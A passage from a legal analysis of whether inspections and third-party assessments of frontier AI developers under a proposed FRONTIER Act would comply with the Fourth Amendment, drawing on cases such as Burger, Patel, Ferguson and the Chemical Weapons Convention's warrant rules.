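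The government would reply that the developer picks the assessor, and that the assessor uses its own professional judgment, including about whether to report more often than the required minimum of every six months. Federal law has long required public companies to hire outside accountants, and few people would call an accountant's visit a federal search. But accountants report mainly to investors, while these assessors report directly to a regulator that can send them back to collect more information.

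Courts have distinguished private searches from government searches in cases about child abuse images online. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that AOL was not a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files, even though the law required it to report any illegal images it found. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit reached the opposite result for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit that had opened an email AOL forwarded to it. The opinion, by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, relied heavily on the special duties and powers that federal statutes gave the center.

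AOL had its own reasons to keep illegal images off its network. A licensed assessor would be more like the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, because its role would also come from a statute. Some AI developers already let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and an assessment that largely continued that work would look more like a private search.

The chance that a court would treat the regular assessments as government searches is perhaps 70 percent, rising to 85 percent for those the Under Secretary orders. The chance is closer to even for the yearly audit. Under the bill, officials may see a redacted copy of the audit report, although another clause appears to require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted one.

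Even if a court found that assessors are government agents, their work could still be lawful. In *Skinner*, the Court voted seven to two to uphold the tests, although they required neither a warrant nor suspicion of the individual worker. It reasoned that the tests were standardized and left little to anyone's discretion, so a judge reviewing a warrant application would have had almost nothing to evaluate. It also noted that alcohol disappears from the blood while officials wait for a warrant.

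An AI assessor has far more discretion than someone collecting a urine sample, because it may ask for anything "reasonably necessary" to its work. The government would therefore do better to defend these requests as it defends subpoenas, by showing that they are relevant and limited and that the company can object.

### Is a court case after the refusal enough?

A developer that refuses an assessor's request risks a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 60-day dispute over one request could expose the developer to $60 million in penalties, and two disputed requests could double that. For a company that barely meets the $5 billion revenue test, $60 million is about 3.6 percent of an average year's revenue.

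The government can't collect any of this without going to court. Either the Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in to the program must sue, and the judge can set a lower amount. A summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the same daily maximum and the same enforcers for breaches of the separate transparency rules.

The government would argue that this court case is a sufficient precompliance review, because a neutral judge hears the company's objections before the company pays anything. *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) partly supports this argument. A mine operator wanted a court to rule on a dispute over union representatives before the operator faced daily fines. The Supreme Court made the operator use the Mine Act's review process, partly because no fine became payable until that process had ended. But the case was about when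 federal courts may hear a challenge, and the operator was not resisting a search.

Developers would reply that *Patel* requires a chance for review before a company faces a penalty, not just before it pays one. Under the bill, the potential penalty grows during the dispute, so a cautious company may hand over the files immediately and never get a ruling. The Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Ex parte Young* (1908), a case about railroad rates. It held that a state may not set penalties so severe that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court.

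A developer could sue first and ask a judge to declare the request unlawful. But the bill doesn't stop the penalties during that lawsuit, and a judge might refuse to suspend them. The developer has the stronger argument, since waiting for review could cost up to $1 million a day, which makes it a poor substitute for review without penalties. There is perhaps a two in five chance that a court would find the later case sufficient. If it didn't, it would probably bar penalties for good-faith disputes and leave the assessments in place.

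Congress could fix the problem without much loss. The same bill gives a developer that receives an emergency order suspending its model 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Congress could create a similar hearing for access disputes, led by an administrative law judge, and start penalties only if the developer disobeys the ruling.

The officials' own demands for unredacted materials raise less of a problem because the U.S. House bill sets no fine for refusing them. The Attorney General would have to ask a judge for an injunction, and the developer would risk contempt only by defying the injunction, much as with an ordinary subpoena.

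However, the assessor must also hand over its supporting materials when officials ask. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the developer, so the developer might lose its chance to object. The government could invoke the third-party doctrine, but the argument would be weak because the developer gave the assessor its files under legal compulsion. A short notice period would solve this problem too.

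### When is consent valid?

Officials don't need a warrant if someone with authority over a place freely agrees to let them in. Under *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), courts look at all the circumstances to decide whether consent was voluntary, and officers needn't tell people that they may refuse. But letting officers in because they claim a legal right to enter is not consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman opened her door after officers told her they had a search warrant. In court, the prosecution relied on her consent instead of a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the consent was invalid.

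If an AI inspector wrongly told a data center manager that the law required immediate entry, the manager's consent might not be valid. The person who consents must also have authority over the space. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, the landlord of a shared data center could open the corridors to inspectors but not a tenant's locked cage. A company can also limit its consent to one hall, and can generally withdraw it.

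### Can a license require consent in advance?

If a license requires consent to inspections, a company must agree before it knows when inspectors will come or what they will want, and it can't operate if it refuses. The government would cite *Biswell*, where the gun dealer had accepted his license knowing that inspections came with it.

If agreeing to inspections as a condition of a license were enough by itself, Congress could have avoided the result in *Barlow's* by making every employer get a license and agree to warrantless inspections. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), the Court rejected a similar maneuver by California, which had made a private trucking firm accept the duties of a public carrier before it could use the highways. The Court thought that otherwise constitutional guarantees could be "manipulated out of existence." More recently, kennel owners in Kansas won their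 case even though the state treated a kennel license as consent to inspections.

Courts have not been very consistent in applying the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York end a mother's welfare payments because she refused a caseworker's home visit. The majority considered the visit reasonable, partly because it was meant to help her child and check how the family used public money. It also noted that refusing was not a crime. A condition is therefore more likely to be upheld if the inspection is reasonable in itself and closely related to what the government is granting.

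An advance agreement to inspection is legally safer if the company can turn down the deal and stay in business. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect its accounts, and the Court held that the contractor had given up its claim to privacy in the records of those contracts. The Court vacated the judgment the next year, but the reasoning remains sensible. An AI company that sells models to the military, or leases federal land for a data center, could similarly agree to inspection of the contract records or the site. If it dislikes the terms, it can sell to someone else or build elsewhere.

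If a federal license to train frontier models required consent to inspection, companies would have no real choice, because one that refused would have to leave the field. If courts decided that frontier AI was not closely regulated, a consent clause alone would have perhaps a one in five chance of supporting warrantless entry. If they decided that it was, the clause would help by giving companies clear notice of what to expect.

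Developers who register under the FRONTIER Act do not thereby consent to entry by officials. Congress could require each developer, as a condition of registration, to name someone at every site who will promptly admit inspectors who have a warrant. This would save time without asking the company to give up any constitutional right.

### May inspectors look for crimes?

In *Burger*, the Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem in letting police officers inspect the business or in prosecuting the owner with what they found. It reasoned that a state may attack the same problem, car theft, with both regulations and criminal laws. It also noted that many places can't afford separate inspectors, so they give the job to the police. An otherwise lawful inspection doesn't become unlawful because the inspector discovers a crime or can make arrests.

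Justice Brennan thought the regulatory purpose in *Burger* was a pretext. Because Burger had admitted having no license or police book, the officers already had proof of the regulatory violations and had no list to compare with the vehicles in the yard. Brennan concluded that their only reason for checking the identification numbers was to find stolen cars, and that a search for that purpose required probable cause.

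The Court later gave more weight to purpose. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police set up six roadblocks and stopped 1,161 vehicles to look for drugs. They made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug crimes. The Court ruled 6–3 against the city because the program's primary purpose was ordinary crime control. It had previously allowed roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, who are an immediate danger on the road.

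The Court went further in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). A public hospital tested pregnant patients' urine for cocaine without their consent and gave positive results to the police under a policy it had developed with local law enforcement. The city said its ultimate goal was to get the women into treatment. The Court found that the immediate goal was to collect evidence that police could use to threaten them with arrest, and it refused to excuse the lack of a warrant.

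These cases left *Burger* in place, and the decisions are reasonably consistent if courts look at a program's main purpose. The junkyard inspections enforced registration and recordkeeping rules, while the roadblocks had no comparable rules to enforce. This reading does not resolve Brennan's concern about officers who use a legitimate program for an improper search.

Lower courts have sometimes addressed whether officials may use an inspection as a pretext for a criminal investigation. In *United States v. Orozco* (2017), Nevada troopers had a tip that a truck driver was carrying drugs, so they stopped him for a supposed safety inspection. They found drugs, but the Ninth Circuit held that the stop was an unlawful pretext because the troopers would not have made it without the tip. An inspection can therefore be unlawful even if the law authorizing it is valid.

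### Sharing findings with prosecutors and intelligence agencies

An AI regulator could lawfully refer to prosecutors a crime that its inspectors discovered by chance. For example, if inspectors compared job logs with a developer's reports and found that an executive had falsified the reports, under *Burger* they could almost certainly tell prosecutors.

The arrangement becomes risky when prosecutors influence the inspection beforehand. Suppose a prosecutor suspects the executive of fraud but lacks probable cause, and asks the regulator to visit the site and bring back the executive's messages. The regulator would be collecting evidence on request, as the Charleston hospital did. Prosecutors should instead get a criminal warrant or use a grand jury subpoena.

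The FRONTIER Act makes this line harder to maintain. It gives unredacted assessment materials to the Attorney General, who would sue for civil penalties under the bill and also heads the department that brings federal prosecutions. The access clause doesn't limit how the Attorney General may use them. The bill also makes willfully violating an emergency order a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Under Secretary may order extra assessments only for the regulatory reasons listed in the bill, which would help show that the program is genuinely administrative. A court would still want to know who requested a particular assessment and why.

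The regulator could protect itself by recording why it chose each site before prosecutors get involved, and by keeping its inspectors out of criminal investigations. Prosecutors could receive referrals but not suggest targets or questions. Police officers could come along to keep inspectors safe, as long as they don't search for anything.

Intelligence agencies often want information for reasons other than prosecution, so the government might argue that *Edmond* and *Ferguson*, which were about crime control, don't apply to them. But in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let the government wiretap domestic groups without a warrant just by claiming that national security was at stake. The Court left open what rule applies to foreign powers and their agents.

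A regulator that discovered that a foreign government had stolen model weights could very probably warn an intelligence agency. Its legal position would be much weaker if the intelligence agency used a routine chip count as cover to read customers' conversations with a chatbot. Reading them would have nothing to do with the law the inspectors were supposed to enforce, and many customers would have privacy claims of their own.

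### Foreign and international inspectors

Under some of the treaty proposals, inspectors from an international body would visit American data centers. The Fourth Amendment would probably still apply, because the inspectors could enter over a company's objection only if US law or US officials let them in. Under the reasoning in *Skinner*, a private or foreign searcher acting under government compulsion is still part of a government search.

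A treaty would not change this. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned military trials of American civilians overseas, four justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free the government from constitutional limits.

The United States already follows this approach for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit American chemical plants. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required a warrant whenever an owner refuses an inspection. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, US officials must get an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, they must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the treaty, and that law has its own warrant procedures.

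An AI treaty could divide inspections in the same way. A visit to count chips at a declared data center would need the owner's consent or an inspection warrant. If another country claimed that an American company was hiding a data center, officials would have to show a judge some evidence for the claim. The Constitution may not require a criminal warrant to search for a hidden data center, since *Barlow's* allows a lower standard for a suspected regulatory violation. But the Senate asked for one in 1997, and a future Senate might do the same.

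The Fourth Amendment would not cover everything a treaty body does. It doesn't restrict foreign officials who study satellite pictures on their own or inspect a data center in their own country, even one owned by an American company. But there is probably a greater than 90 percent chance that it would govern a compelled inspection inside the United States.

A company would have more trouble getting a remedy if the inspectors were international. They commonly have legal immunity, so the company might have to sue the US government instead, and a US judge can't easily recover information that has left the country. A treaty should therefore have US officials escort the inspectors and check everything the inspectors copy before it leaves the building. The inspectors could take home chip counts and hashes, while the weights and detailed logs stayed at the site.
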